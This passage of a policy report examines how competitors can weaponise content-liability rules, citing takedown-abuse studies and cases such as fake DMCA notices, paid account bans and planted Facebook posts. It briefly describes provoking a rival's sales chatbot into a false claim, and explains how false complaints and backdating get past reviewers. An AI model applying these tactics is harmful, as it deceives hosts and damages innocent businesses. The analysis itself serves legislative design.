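# Designing AI content liability rules that competitors cannot turn into weapons

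## How liability for AI-generated deception works and why a rival might exploit it

Content liability law determines who is legally responsible for unlawful material online, whether the person who posted it, the service that stores it, or the company whose software made it. Legislators are now extending that law to AI-generated deception, such as deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video of real people), fake reviews and false advertisements. Each new rule gives someone the power to force material offline or get a company fined, and a business can use that power against a competitor that has done nothing wrong.

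A dispute between two Miami sellers of dog-breed photo books, The Dog Book and Remus Collection, shows how a rival might exploit liability rules. According to Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire*, The Dog Book alleges in a federal lawsuit that Remus accused it of copyright infringement in August 2026, and that a Remus principal and others then asked their Instagram followers to report the shop for fraud. Instagram suspended the shop's account on September 7 and a replacement account two days later. In early October, Instagram's owner, Meta, received six copyright complaints about the shop's pictures and acted on them. Soon afterwards, a man told the shop that he was behind the complaints and that a client was paying him $1,000 to get it banned. He offered to withdraw them if the shop took its own pages down for 30 hours so that he could collect his fee. The Dog Book puts its losses above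 $600,000. No court has ruled on these allegations, and the defendants have not yet appeared.

The six complaints all named The Dog Book itself as the owner of the pictures. If the shop's account is right, a reviewer at Meta who checked ownership would have found the claim correct, because only the sender's identity was false.

### Who can be liable, and for what

Suppose an AI-written advertisement falsely states that a space heater has passed a safety test. Three parties might be liable. The uploader is the seller who posted the advertisement. The host is the service that stores or shows what its users supply, in this case perhaps an online marketplace. The AI developer is the company that builds or offers the system that wrote the text. One company can fill two of these roles, as Meta does when it runs an advertiser's copy that its own AI tool helped write.

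Whether any of them is liable depends on the liability trigger, the fact that somebody must prove first. There are four common ones.

- Publication: the plaintiff proves that the defendant published the material and that it was unlawful. The defendant's state of mind does not matter. Lawyers call this strict liability.
- Notice: the plaintiff proves that someone told the defendant about the specific material and that the defendant failed to act in time.
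- Knowledge: the plaintiff proves that the defendant knew about the unlawful material (actual knowledge) or should have known about it (constructive knowledge).
- Intent: the plaintiff proves that the defendant meant to deceive, or meant to help someone else deceive.

A rival can create some of these facts without the defendant's help. Under a publication trigger, the rival only needs to get unlawful material onto the defendant's site. Under a notice trigger, it only needs to send a letter, and a sufficiently detailed letter may also establish knowledge. A rival cannot create another company's intent this way, but intent is also the hardest of the four for honest victims to prove.

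### Three existing protections

Most drafting starts from three laws that already limit what hosts owe.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a host as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. Lawyers usually call it an immunity, but in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described it as a defense to liability that does not prevent a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

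That last distinction costs hosts money. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, an article for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that hosts will now have to fight long, expensive cases before a court dismisses them. A competitor can therefore impose legal costs on a host even with a weak claim.

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gives hosts a safe harbor, which protects them from paying damages for their users' copyright infringements if they meet certain conditions. As the U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Section 512 of Title 17*, a host must remove material "expeditiously" after receiving a valid takedown notice, a formal complaint that identifies the material. The uploader can reply with a counter-notice, and the host then restores the material after ten to fourteen business days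 unless the complainant has gone to court. The host must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts.

Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) shields a host from liability for what its users store as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal content. To be shielded from claims for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it stays protected only if it promptly removes the content or blocks access to it.

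The gap between the two American laws helps explain why a fight over dog books was conducted through copyright forms. Section 230 does not cover intellectual property, so an American host has a strong defense if someone complains that an advertisement is misleading, but its safe harbor is at stake if the complaint is that the same advertisement infringes copyright. The host has no duty to comply, as the Copyright Office points out, but if it ignores a valid notice, it gives up that protection to keep one customer's post online.

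European hosts face a similar choice over any kind of illegal content. Recital 22 of the DSA, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reprints in *Chapter II*, allows a sufficiently precise notice to give a host actual knowledge. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) rightly note in *The EU Digital Services Act* that a conditional exemption gives hosts less reason to remove material out of fear than no exemption would. But this holds only until a notice arrives. The host then has to judge whether the complaint is right, and may be liable if it wrongly keeps the material up. This encourages over-removal, the removal of lawful material to avoid liability.

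AI developers have much less legal protection than platforms that host other people's content. Section 230 protects a company against claims over information from "another" provider, and the statute counts as a provider anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. An expert told Fortune (2025) that the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content, though no court had settled the question. Courts have since begun to distinguish between writing content and recommending it. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a March 2026 ruling that denied Meta the defense because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to advertisers' copy. The case later failed on other grounds. In November, the Ninth Circuit's unpublished, nonprecedential ruling in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026)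 still applied Section 230 to a claim about Instagram's recommendation algorithms, because users had supplied the underlying content.

European law also supports treating AI-generated text as the developer's own content. The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, which is a poor fit for text that the developer's own system composes. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a Munich court had barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries because the court considered the summaries Google's own content.

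### What AI changes

Generative AI makes deception easier. One person can produce a hundred fake reviews, or a convincing video of a company's chief executive, in an afternoon. It makes complaining easier by just as much. A takedown notice is a short formal document, and a language model can write one that cites the right statute, describes the material precisely and reads as if a lawyer wrote it. The same tools can produce a backdated web page or a forged certificate to support the notice. A reviewer who once rejected clumsy complaints on sight now has to investigate polished ones.

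The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers real and AI-generated intimate images published without consent. Platforms have 48 hours to comply with a valid request and face civil fines of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Other measures target AI apps and their developers. Minnesota has passed a law against apps that undress people in photographs, and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has sued to block it, as Techdirt reported in August 2026. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

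These laws address real harms, and a victim of a sexual deepfake has good reason to want it removed within two days. But a short deadline leaves less time to check a complaint, and a large fine makes it expensive to reject one that turns out to be valid.

### Three ways to abuse the rules

A **false complaint** is a complaint against lawful material, including one that rests on a forged identity, date or document. The six notices against The Dog Book would qualify if its allegations hold up. False complaints are not limited to copyright. *Amazon Merchant Takedown Notice Attack Spills Over to Court* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a camera seller that accused a competitor of knowingly reporting its genuine goods to Amazon as counterfeits. The court let the seller's defamation claim go ahead.

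A **planted violation** is unlawful material that an adversary puts on a target's service or account to get the target punished. For example, a furniture maker might post fifty AI-written reviews on a rival's site, praising the rival's chairs in suspiciously similar words, then report the rival for publishing fake reviews.

A **provoked violation** is unlawful output that an adversary prompts a target's AI system to produce in order to use it against the target. For example, a company could question a competitor's sales chatbot for hours until it makes a false claim about a product, then give a regulator a screenshot.

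False complaints need a different remedy from planted or provoked violations. Carefully examining the material can expose a false complaint, since the material is lawful. When a rival has planted or provoked a violation, the same examination confirms the accusation, because the reviews really are fake or the chatbot really did make the claim. Only evidence about who caused the material, such as account records or the full log of prompts, reveals the attack.

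### What the adversary stands to gain

Simple arithmetic shows when a false complaint pays. Let E be the adversary's expected gain:

E = q·d·m − c − s·F

Here q is the chance that the complaint works, d is the number of days the target stays offline, and m is the profit that moves from the target to the adversary on each of those days. The complaint costs c to prepare and send, and the adversary faces a chance s of a sanction of size F.

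The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates from data. Suppose a complaint has a 50% chance of success (q = 0.5), and success takes a shop offline for ten days (d = 10) and diverts $200 of profit a day (m = $200). The complaint costs $50 to send and carries a 1% chance of a $10,000 sanction. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 10 × 200 = $1,000. Subtracting the $50 and the expected sanction of 0.01 × 10,000 = $100 gives E = $850.

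The attack would become unprofitable if the shop came back online soon enough or if a sanction were likely enough. Each day offline is worth 0.5 × 200 = $100 to the adversary, and the costs come to $150, so the gain disappears if the shop is back within 1.5 days. If the shop stays offline for the full ten days, the adversary has $950 left after paying for the complaint, and the expected sanction cancels that gain when the probability of a sanction, s, reaches 9.5%.

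Other changes to the same example move the result by very different amounts.

| Change to the example | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| None | $850 |
| The complaint costs nothing (c = 0) | $900 |
| The complaint is more convincing (q = 0.75) | $1,350 |
| The target is offline for 14 days | $1,250 |
| The target is offline for 60 days | $5,850 |
| The adversary hires a vendor (c = $1,000) | −$100 |
| Few customers switch to the adversary (m = $30) | $0 |

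Making complaints free adds only $50 to an adversary's gain from a single attack. AI helps the adversary more by making complaints believable and practical to send in large numbers. The shopping site Temu alleges that its competitor Shein sent it tens of thousands of copyright claims, many of them false, according to *The Competition Between Temu and Shein Moves Into a Courtroom* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog.

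Ten days offline is a modest assumption. Under the DMCA's timetable, a shop that sends its counter-notice within the hour still waits at least ten business days, or 14 calendar days, which is more than nine times the break-even point. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) attributes much of the system's abuse to this imbalance between quick removal and slow restoration. The Helsinki Times (2026) complained that false copyright claims had kept its articles out of Google's search results for months while its counter-notices waited to be processed. This is the newspaper's account of its own dispute, but it suggests that the 60-day row is plausible.

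The vendor row fits the dog-book case. At $1,000 a job, the buyer needs the target offline for 11 days to break even, and one of the messages the contractor forwarded specified that the payment was for a "definitive" ban. The last row shows why such attacks should cluster among close substitutes. A customer who cannot buy a $120 dog book from one Miami seller may well buy it from the other, whereas most customers of a shop in a crowded market will scatter among dozens of competitors. The target's loss can be many times m, but the extra damage does not affect the adversary's calculation.

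The formula also covers planted and provoked violations, with c as the cost of planting the material or prompting the system and q as the chance that the authorities or the host punish the target. A fine on the target benefits the adversary only to the extent that it weakens the target as a competitor, unless the law lets the adversary collect some of the money. In that case the award adds to the adversary's gain, and the attack can be profitable even if no customers switch.

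## How often complaints are false, and how rivals have used them

Whether an attack is worthwhile depends heavily on q, the chance that a complaint against lawful material succeeds. Researchers have rarely tried to measure q directly. Instead, they have counted takedown notices with visible defects, while platforms have counted notices their own staff reject as dishonest. Nearly all of this evidence concerns copyright. The DMCA prescribes what a notice must contain, and some companies send copies of the notices they receive to Lumen, a public archive at Harvard formerly called Chilling Effects, where researchers can read them.

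Most of the figures count requests rather than notices. Each request is for the removal of one item, usually one web address, and a single notice can contain thousands of requests. In *Copyrighting Copywrongs*, Seng (2021) counted an average of 453 requests per notice that Google received in 2015.

### An early count of complaints against competitors

In 2006 Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter published what Seng describes as the most quoted study of takedown notices. They read all 876 notices the archive had collected between January 2002 and August 2005. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reports that nearly 10% of the notices lacked something the statute requires and that 31% raised serious questions about the copyright claim itself, such as whether the target could rely on fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying for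 purposes like criticism.

Urban and Quilter also found that more than half of the notices asking Google to drop a link came from businesses targeting apparent competitors, according to the blogger ugasser (2005), who summarized the findings in *Sec. 512* shortly before they were published. None of the later studies described below repeated that count.

This figure is the share of complaints that came from rivals, not the share that were false. Competitors do copy each other's product pictures, and a rival's complaint can be entirely justified. Google also received only 734 notices between March 2002 and August 2005, according to Erickson and Kretschmer (2019), in *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability*. In 2025, rights holders reported more than five billion web addresses to Google Search, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, which is about 734 every five seconds. The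 early figure does show that business rivals were among the main users of the procedure when notices were few and written by hand.

### Interviews and two samples from 2013

Ten years later, Urban and colleagues reported three studies together. For the first, they surveyed and interviewed staff at 29 online services and six organizations that send notices in bulk. Staff at nearly every service described people deliberately misusing the procedure. The motives they gave included harassing competitors, settling personal disputes and silencing critics. Some services that offered music had received sudden floods of notices, which their staff suspected were attempts by rights holders to keep the services out of the market.

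These accounts establish that the practice is widespread across services, but not how common it is within any one service. Staff remember spectacular frauds better than routine notices, and outsiders cannot check the stories because the interviews were confidential.

The interviews are better evidence on how services respond. Most respondents said they removed material when unsure about the claim, and four services reported a removal rate of 100%. One provider with a careful review board still described each refusal as "betting the company". Several respondents considered a first-time or low-volume sender the best predictor of a bad notice. Staff at one service checked whether unfamiliar senders existed and sometimes found that they did not.

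The second study used a random sample of 1,826 requests from the 108 million that reached Lumen between May and October 2013. Almost all concerned Google Search. A search engine links to pages that others store, so it is not a host in this report's sense, but the DMCA gives it a similar safe harbor with a similar notice. The researchers and a team of law students compared the work named in each request with the page it targeted, if that page still existed.

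In 4.2% of the requests, the targeted page plainly did not contain the work the sender named. One record-industry notice about songs by the singer Usher pointed to a film called *The House of Usher*. Another sender, acting for the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, targeted page 280 of the search results for "real estate agent".

The more widely quoted figure is 28.4%, the share of requests that raised a clear question about validity. More than half of those, 15.4% of the sample, did not meet the statute's formal requirements, typically because the link led to a page listing many works and the reviewer could not tell which one the sender meant. Another 7.3% targeted possible fair use, and 2.3% concerned something copyright does not cover. The total is 31% in the peer-reviewed version of the study, according to the Copyright Evidence Wiki's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*.

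The mistakes came mostly from careless use of software, with little sign of malice. Members of Google's program for trusted bulk senders submitted 95.4% of the requests, and more than two-thirds of the sample targeted file-sharing or file-search sites.

The third study covers complainants who look more like the ones a new law on deepfakes or fake reviews would attract. It used a separate random sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, most of them from individuals and small businesses. Of these requests, 70.2% raised substantive questions. One person had sent more than half of the sample, all of it about matters other than copyright. Without that person's requests, the share falls to 36.8%, which is still higher than among the bulk senders. WILMAP's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), a commentary on the research, treats the image-search sample as a crude proxy for what small services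 receive. That seems reasonable but is still a guess, because the small services interviewed did not supply their notices for coding.

### What the critics got right

News outlets reported the headline rate without the caveats, and critics objected. One detailed critique, *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, posted on Nova Southeastern University's copyright site, objects that the sample consists almost entirely of notices to Google, that Google helped pay for the research, and that the report lumps clerical errors together with abuse. It also points out that the researchers never interviewed any targets of notices or small senders.

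Urban and colleagues had anticipated several of these points in their report. They acknowledged that Google received 99.4% of the notices in their data and that the results "cannot be extrapolated to the entire world of notice sending". They interviewed a wide range of services partly to make up for this. They also stated that neither funder directed the work or saw the results before publication. The critic accepts that statement but argues that the report's positions still suit Google.

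The objection about clerical errors is largely fair. The report breaks its total into categories, so a reader can separate a missing title from a baseless claim, but it sorts defects by type and not by motive. The researchers did not present 28.4% as the rate of abuse, and a drafter who cites it that way is mistaken.

The critic also doubts the fair-use figures because the reviewers flagged possible defenses without analyzing them as a court would. This objection has a limited effect, because at least 21% of the sample would still raise questions even if every one of those flags were wrong.

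The critic overstates the sampling error, warning that the results could be off by as many as seven million requests. The researchers estimated that about 4.5 million requests targeted the wrong material, with a range of two million to seven million, so the error would be around 2.5 million at most. Even that range is wider than it needs to be, because the researchers applied the largest margin of error that a sample of 1,826 can have. The standard formula for a share as small as 4.2% gives a range of roughly 3.6 million to 5.5 million.

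Two other gaps in the data mean the true defect rate is probably higher than the report's. In 26% of cases the reviewers could not examine the targeted material, often because it was already offline, and they assumed those requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. If wrong targets were as common among those requests as among the rest, the 4.2% would rise to about 5.7%. Google also withheld some of the notices it had rejected.

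### Why a high removal rate proves little

Finally, the critic reasonably asks how Google could report complying with about 97% of requests if nearly 30% were questionable. The 97% figure measures how often Google complied, not whether the requests were valid, and it would be just as high if Google had accepted every claim as true.

Google has sometimes granted takedown requests that contained errors. In a 2015 paper that Erickson and Kretschmer summarize, Seng found three cases in which senders had wrongly named a company's employee as the copyright owner. The errors affected 380,379 requests over several months, and Google granted more than 90% of those requests.

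Removal rates have stayed high. In the first half of 2026, Microsoft accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million web addresses that complainants asked it to remove from Bing search results, not counting requests that failed a preliminary check. This kind of figure is more useful to someone planning a false complaint than an accuracy study. Most of the requests come from established bulk senders with real claims, so the figure doesn't measure how often false complaints succeed, but it suggests that a notice that looks like theirs usually will.

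Seng's 2021 study used software to examine every copyright notice to Google in the archive from 2011 to 2015, about 3.3 million in total. At least 5.5% did not describe the copyrighted work, and at least 9.8% contained empty requests, named the wrong site or pointed to dead links. Because the study covered every notice, these figures have no sampling error. But the software could detect only missing or impossible entries, so it could not identify a false notice that was filled in properly.

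Seng also found that almost all of the notices contained the required signature and sworn statements, so a reviewer can learn almost nothing about a sender's honesty from their presence. He mentions an industry representative's claim that 5% to 10% of DMCA notices are fraudulent, but notes that the representative cited no evidence.

### Two experiments with fake complaints

Erickson and Kretschmer reviewed the empirical research on copyright takedowns from 1998 to 2018 and concluded that the potential for abuse is real but "likely over-stated". Their main argument is that rights holders concentrate on outright piracy and largely tolerate fans who reuse their work, because sending notices and pursuing individual users costs money.

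That is plausible for record companies, but it does not apply to a business that wants a competitor's shop offline, because that business gains from the removal whether or not anybody copied anything.

The review also describes two small experiments that come closest to measuring q. In one, Ahlert, Marsden and Yung (2004) posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is long out of copyright, on web pages hosted by one British and one American provider. They complained from an anonymous email address in the name of an invented John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. The British provider blocked the page at once. The American provider asked for a statement that the complaint was accurate and made in good faith, and the researchers stopped there.

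In the other experiment, Sjoera Nas (2004) did the same with an 1871 Dutch text at ten providers in the Netherlands. Seven removed or blocked it, two ignored the complaint, and one refused because it recognized that the text was out of copyright.

Eight of the twelve providers acted on a complaint from a fictitious person about a nonexistent right. These results suggest that the 50% success rate assumed in the earlier worked example was not too high. Still, twelve providers in 2004 are weak evidence for any particular rate, and Erickson and Kretschmer rightly add that support staff cannot be expected to recognize every old text. They also think that requiring a formal statement may deter abuse. It stopped the academics, but the T-shirt case below shows that it does not stop everyone.

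### What YouTube's reviewers catch

Platforms can see things that outside researchers cannot, such as whether ten complainants share one device. YouTube publishes a report on its copyright tools that separates honest mistakes from abuse. It counts a removal request as abusive when its reviewers conclude that somebody intentionally and maliciously made a likely false claim of ownership. It counts a request as merely invalid if, for example, the sender left out information or was complaining about a trademark rather than copyright. The figures below cover July to December 2023.

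| Tool | Who can use it | Material removed | Abusive | Invalid | Removals that drew a counter-notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public webform | Anyone | 86.30% | 6.17% | 6.48% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Approved users | 94.93% | 0.96% | 4.04% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | Approved users | 98.60% | 0.00% | 1.34% | 1.5% |

In the first half of 2021, 8.6% of requests submitted through the webform, which anyone can fill in, were abusive, meaning that they looked deliberately false to reviewers, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. The share was still above 6% in 2025. The much lower rates for tools with restricted access suggest that controlling access keeps most abusers out. But different people use those tools, so a drafter cannot assume that webform users would submit fewer abusive requests if they had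 access to them.

The 6.17% includes only the false claims that reviewers caught. When a false claim fools them, YouTube removes the video and records the request under "content removed", with the honest ones. If reviewers caught four out of five false claims, the successful ones would make up another 1.5% of all requests, and if they caught half, another 6.2%. A platform with worse reviewers would therefore report less abuse. Any law that requires hosts to publish abuse rates has to account for this, since a low rate can mean either that few claims are false or that reviewers miss many of them.

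Counter-notices are also a poor measure of how many complaints are false. Uploaders answered 7.5% of webform removals with one, but YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of counter-notices across its tools to the complainant and rejected 75.8%. Its reasons for rejection include missing legal details and explanations such as having credited the owner, which is not a defense. Service staff told Urban and colleagues that many users are too frightened to reply, and the figures leave out any innocent uploaders among them.

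YouTube lists "Competitor" among the common types of abuser, alongside impersonators, people managing their reputation and "backdaters", who pretend to have created something first. It gives no numbers for any of them.

### What nobody has counted

No study measures how many false complaints competitors file across all hosts. Researchers would need to know which complaints were false, which complainants were rivals of their targets, and how many complaints each host received. Outsiders can rarely establish the first two even for a single complaint, because complainants can hide behind agents and invented names.

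The available data leave out most of the places where small businesses compete. Companies contribute to Lumen voluntarily, and only a handful do so regularly. Google submits notices about its search engine but not about YouTube. None of the studies above has a comparable sample from Instagram or an online marketplace.

The number of takedown requests does not show how many are false. *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* (Van der Sar, December 2026) reported that most of the addresses submitted by November's largest sender, the parent company of Pornhub, were not in Google's search index. Requests like these are pointless but not necessarily false, and they inflate the total used to calculate any rate of abuse.

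Evidence from outside copyright is even scarcer, although most laws on AI-generated deception will operate there. One exception is Germany's 2017 law on social networks, known as NetzDG. It required large platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint or face fines that started at up to €5 million. Erickson and Kretschmer report that in the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 21.2% of the 1,704 items people reported under the law, YouTube 27.1% of 214,827 and Twitter 10.8% of 264,818.

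Those rates are far below the 97% or more for copyright notices to search engines. They may mean that people reported a lot of lawful material or that the platforms wrongly rejected valid complaints, and we can't tell which from the totals. Either way, they are evidence against the prediction that heavy fines and a short deadline will make a host delete everything people report. But all three companies could afford reviewers, and a small forum facing the same fine might well have deleted everything.

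### Sixty-five accounts against rival T-shirt shops

The best-documented use of false complaints against competitors became public because it cost Google money and Google sued. According to Google's *Complaint* (2023) in a federal court in California, two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, used at least 65 Google accounts to file false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. Most of the addresses belonged to independent online shops, particularly sellers of printed T-shirts, and the defendants appeared to have T-shirt sites of their own. Google suspected them of targeting another half a million addresses in the same way.

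The notices were crude. The senders, who all signed under penalty of perjury, claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and several sports teams. Writing as Musk, they objected to a shirt that said "Pharmacy Technician". They sometimes entered "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" as the company name. MyFrogtees LLC gave the address of a family home in Albuquerque whose owner had never heard of the company. Google also linked Nguyen to an account that had posted a YouTube video explaining how to use fake DMCA complaints to reach the top of Google's search results in three minutes.

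Many of the notices got pages removed temporarily. In the worst case, the defendants targeted more than 35,000 pages of one Google advertising customer between August and December 2022. Traffic to the customer's pages dropped during the holiday season, and the customer and its sellers lost more than $5 million in revenue before Google restored the pages. Google estimated its own loss at $2 million to $3 million.

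Google's lawyers wrote that a notice containing every element the DMCA lists "likely will trigger removal by Google", whether or not anything in it is true. They argued that Google cannot know who owns a design, and that the DMCA therefore puts the burden of honesty on the complainant. That is a fair reading of the statute, but the burden has no practical effect on a sender nobody can find.

Free Google accounts also helped the senders, who could spread their requests over dozens of identities, at an average of about 1,800 web addresses per account. The DMCA does not require search engines to tell the target about a complaint, as Urban and colleagues explain, so a shop might not learn that its pages had vanished from search results until its sales fell.

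Google sued under section 512(f), the DMCA's remedy for knowingly false notices, and for breach of its terms of service. The defendants never appeared, so nobody contested Google's account of the facts at a trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024) on September 27. The order permanently bars the defendants from sending Google false copyright notices, creating Google accounts, promoting their sites through Google's products or using those products to harm others. It includes no damages figure, and the shops that lost their listings were not parties to the case.

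The case also shows what the sampling studies would miss. Google mentions in its complaint that it receives requests against more than 600 million addresses a year. Even if the defendants had made all of their 117,000 proven requests in one year, these would be about 0.02% of the total. A random sample of 1,826 requests, the size that Urban and colleagues used, would contain 0.36 of them on average, and most likely none. A scheme can therefore cost one retailer millions of dollars without noticeably changing the overall error rate. A drafter who wants to know how much harm false complaints do needs figures on losses per target, which nobody has published.

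### A ban for sale

The Dog Book's lawsuit, filed in Florida in November 2026, describes a more personal kind of attack. Its allegations remain untested in court.

Checking ownership would not have stopped the six notices, because they were in the shop's own name. Comparing the complainant with the accused would have exposed them, since both appeared to be the same business.

The notices could lead to the loss of the whole account, as well as the six posts. Meta warns users by email that it closes the accounts of repeat infringers "when appropriate", as Van der Sar points out. Each successful notice therefore removes a picture and brings the account closer to closure, so a complaint about a photograph of a dachshund can threaten an entire business.

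The shop accuses a commercial vendor who goes by the name Fix My Brand. He allegedly sells account suspensions and runs a Telegram channel with 199 subscribers, where he describes himself as a "Specialist in Account Ban + Unban". Because the person who files a notice can also withdraw it, he could charge a customer to file one and then charge the target to withdraw it.

According to its own messages, The Dog Book went along with the vendor's proposed shutdown at least once and took its pages offline during a weekend. The pages came back after 18 hours instead of the agreed 30. The vendor complained that he had not been paid and threatened to take down the Instagram account.

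It is much less certain that the rival publisher was the client. The shop asked the vendor whether Remus Collection and its principals had ordered the bans, and he answered "Yes". He also forwarded messages that he said came from the person directing him. But the shop had supplied the names, and the vendor was negotiating with it at the time, so he had reason to tell it what it wanted to hear. The earlier suspensions are ambiguous too. Instagram disabled the shop's first replacement account one day after Remus's lawyer agreed in writing that Remus would stop calling the shop a scam. That could have been part of a continuing campaign, or Instagram enforcing its original ban.

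Copyright forms were only one method. The shop says that in recent weeks people reported its Facebook accounts more than 400 times for sexually explicit content, although the accounts show only dogs and books. If a platform treats many reports as a sign that something is wrong, someone can buy reports to make the public seem outraged. It is unclear from the lawsuit how much weight Meta gave these reports.

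Paid reporting services are hard to study. Van der Sar knows of no earlier American lawsuit against a vendor that allegedly sells takedowns and suspensions. One channel with 199 subscribers and one quoted price of $1,000 show that somebody offered the service, but not how many businesses buy it. Customers have reason to keep quiet, and so do many targets, since a shop that has just regained its account may not want to provoke another complaint.

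### Backdated posts on Meta

Another group of cases involves alleged backdating. Earlier in 2026, Van der Sar reported that scammers had allegedly used forged dates to abuse Meta's Rights Manager, a tool that lets rights holders find and act on copies of their videos. The scammers allegedly claimed other creators' videos and brought copyright strikes, which can lead to account closure, against those creators.

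Backdating works because people usually settle arguments about copying by asking who posted first. An adversary who can make a copy look older than the original will win that comparison, and the real creator will appear to be the thief. YouTube lists backdaters among its common types of abuser, which suggests that the problem is not confined to Meta.

This works because the procedure accepts a date the complainant controls as proof that the complainant published first. A host has reliable records of when its own servers received a file, but not of when a page appeared on somebody else's website, and the user may have chosen the date shown on a post. A reviewer who compares two displayed dates is therefore comparing a reliable record with a claim by an interested party.

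False complaints do more harm when made through matching tools, because these tools act on many videos at once. YouTube limits access to its matching tool, Content ID, partly for that reason. One bad reference file, the sample that the system compares uploads with, can affect thousands of videos. In one accidental case, a news channel uploaded public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and the system made claims against everyone else who had used it, including NASA. Around the time of YouTube's first transparency report, federal prosecutors charged two men with taking millions of dollars in advertising revenue by posing as rights holders.

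## Planted and provoked violations

A planted violation is still unlawful, so a reviewer who examines it will only confirm the complaint. To uncover the abuse, the reviewer has to find out who put the material there, which the material itself rarely shows. A furniture shop that buys fake reviews for its own chairs may use the same vendor as a rival that wants to frame the shop, and the two sets of reviews will look alike. An innocent shop has to prove that it did not buy the reviews, mostly with records that only the host holds. A guilty shop can also claim that a rival framed it, and a law that excused every shop making this claim would lead all the guilty shops to make it.

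Lawmakers can avoid the question of who posted the material by holding the host responsible regardless, as the EU's Court of Justice did in *Russmedia* for certain personal data in advertisements. That helps the person in the advertisement, but it also lets anyone who can post on a host's site create a violation there.

Everyone may agree on who typed the prompt in a provoked violation, but they disagree about whether the output shows how the AI system treats its ordinary users or only what a determined person can get out of it.

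### The Facebook groups of May 2019

The best-confirmed case of planting involved Facebook groups for sharing jokes. The largest, Crossovers Nobody Asked For, had nearly 500,000 members. According to The Yappie's *How an Indonesian 'Zuccing' campaign sparked mass panic*, outsiders allegedly joined popular groups, filled them with violent or pornographic posts and mass-reported the groups until Facebook took them down. Facebook users called this tactic "zuccing".

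*Indonesian Reporting Commission Facebook Takedowns*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, dates the removal of the main group to May 13, 2019. Its members opened a replacement called CNAF Season 2, which disappeared the next day. The entry also lists Top Tier Sad Memes and Tom and Jerry Cheeseposting among the groups removed. By May 15, the news had spread and administrators of other groups were hiding their groups from public search.

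On Thursday, Facebook told reporters that it had removed several groups after detecting prohibited content. "We since discovered that this content was posted to sabotage legitimate, non-violating Groups," its spokesperson added. The company said it was restoring them.

This is strong evidence that sabotage took place. Facebook could see which accounts had posted the material, and by admitting the sabotage it also admitted that it had punished the wrong people.

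The evidence about who did it is much weaker. Rumors blamed a collective called the Indonesian Reporting Commission. Thalen describes an apology in *Facebook meme groups go ‘Secret’ after targeted reporting spree*, in which the collective's supposed leader admitted the attacks and said he had wanted to remove hate speech and jokes about religion. But angry users had already published what they believed were his personal details, according to The Next Web's *Here’s why your Facebook groups went secret overnight* (2019), so he may have confessed falsely under pressure. Facebook did not specify who was responsible. VICE reporters confirmed in *Thousands of Facebook Groups Go Secret in Fear of the Great ‘Zuccing’* that the main group had been suspended but could not establish exactly why.

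Even the length of the outage is uncertain. Administrators told VICE that the main group was gone for a few hours, but The Next Web found it still missing on May 16. If Know Your Meme's starting date is right, the group was offline for about three days or more.

The attack also hurt groups it had not targeted. VICE found that a limited number of groups had gone down but that thousands had made themselves "secret", so new members could no longer find them. According to The Next Web, Facebook allowed this change only once every 28 days and gave administrators 24 hours to reverse it, which could keep a cautious group hidden for four weeks. A small marketplace that feared planted violations could likewise protect itself by turning away new sellers and reviewers, and its established competitors would benefit without attacking anyone.

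Facebook was enforcing its own rules, and the alleged motive was not commercial. The case still matters for legislation because a law that fines hosts for prohibited material gives every host the same reason to remove material before investigating.

An earlier case shows how easily outsiders can mistake something else for sabotage. On April 25, 2016, several large Facebook groups supporting the presidential candidate Bernie Sanders, including one with 118,000 members, vanished at about the same time. Supporters blamed Hillary Clinton's side for flooding the groups with pornography. Snopes' *Bernie Sanders Facebook Groups Controversy* (2016) recounts that an officer of a pro-Clinton group acknowledged that a former member had harassed Sanders groups. But the Sanders campaign's own digital manager said that a Facebook bug had closed many groups, including some unrelated to Sanders. Facebook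 confirmed neither version. The groups were back before midnight, and the public record does not show whether planted content caused any of the closures.

### Five-star reviews as a weapon

The Verge reported the best-known commercial case in December 2018. Zac Plansky sold rifle scopes on Amazon, and one night 16 five-star reviews appeared on a product that usually received about one a day. Many described a different scope. Plansky reported the reviews to Amazon, which suspended him about two weeks later for manipulating reviews.

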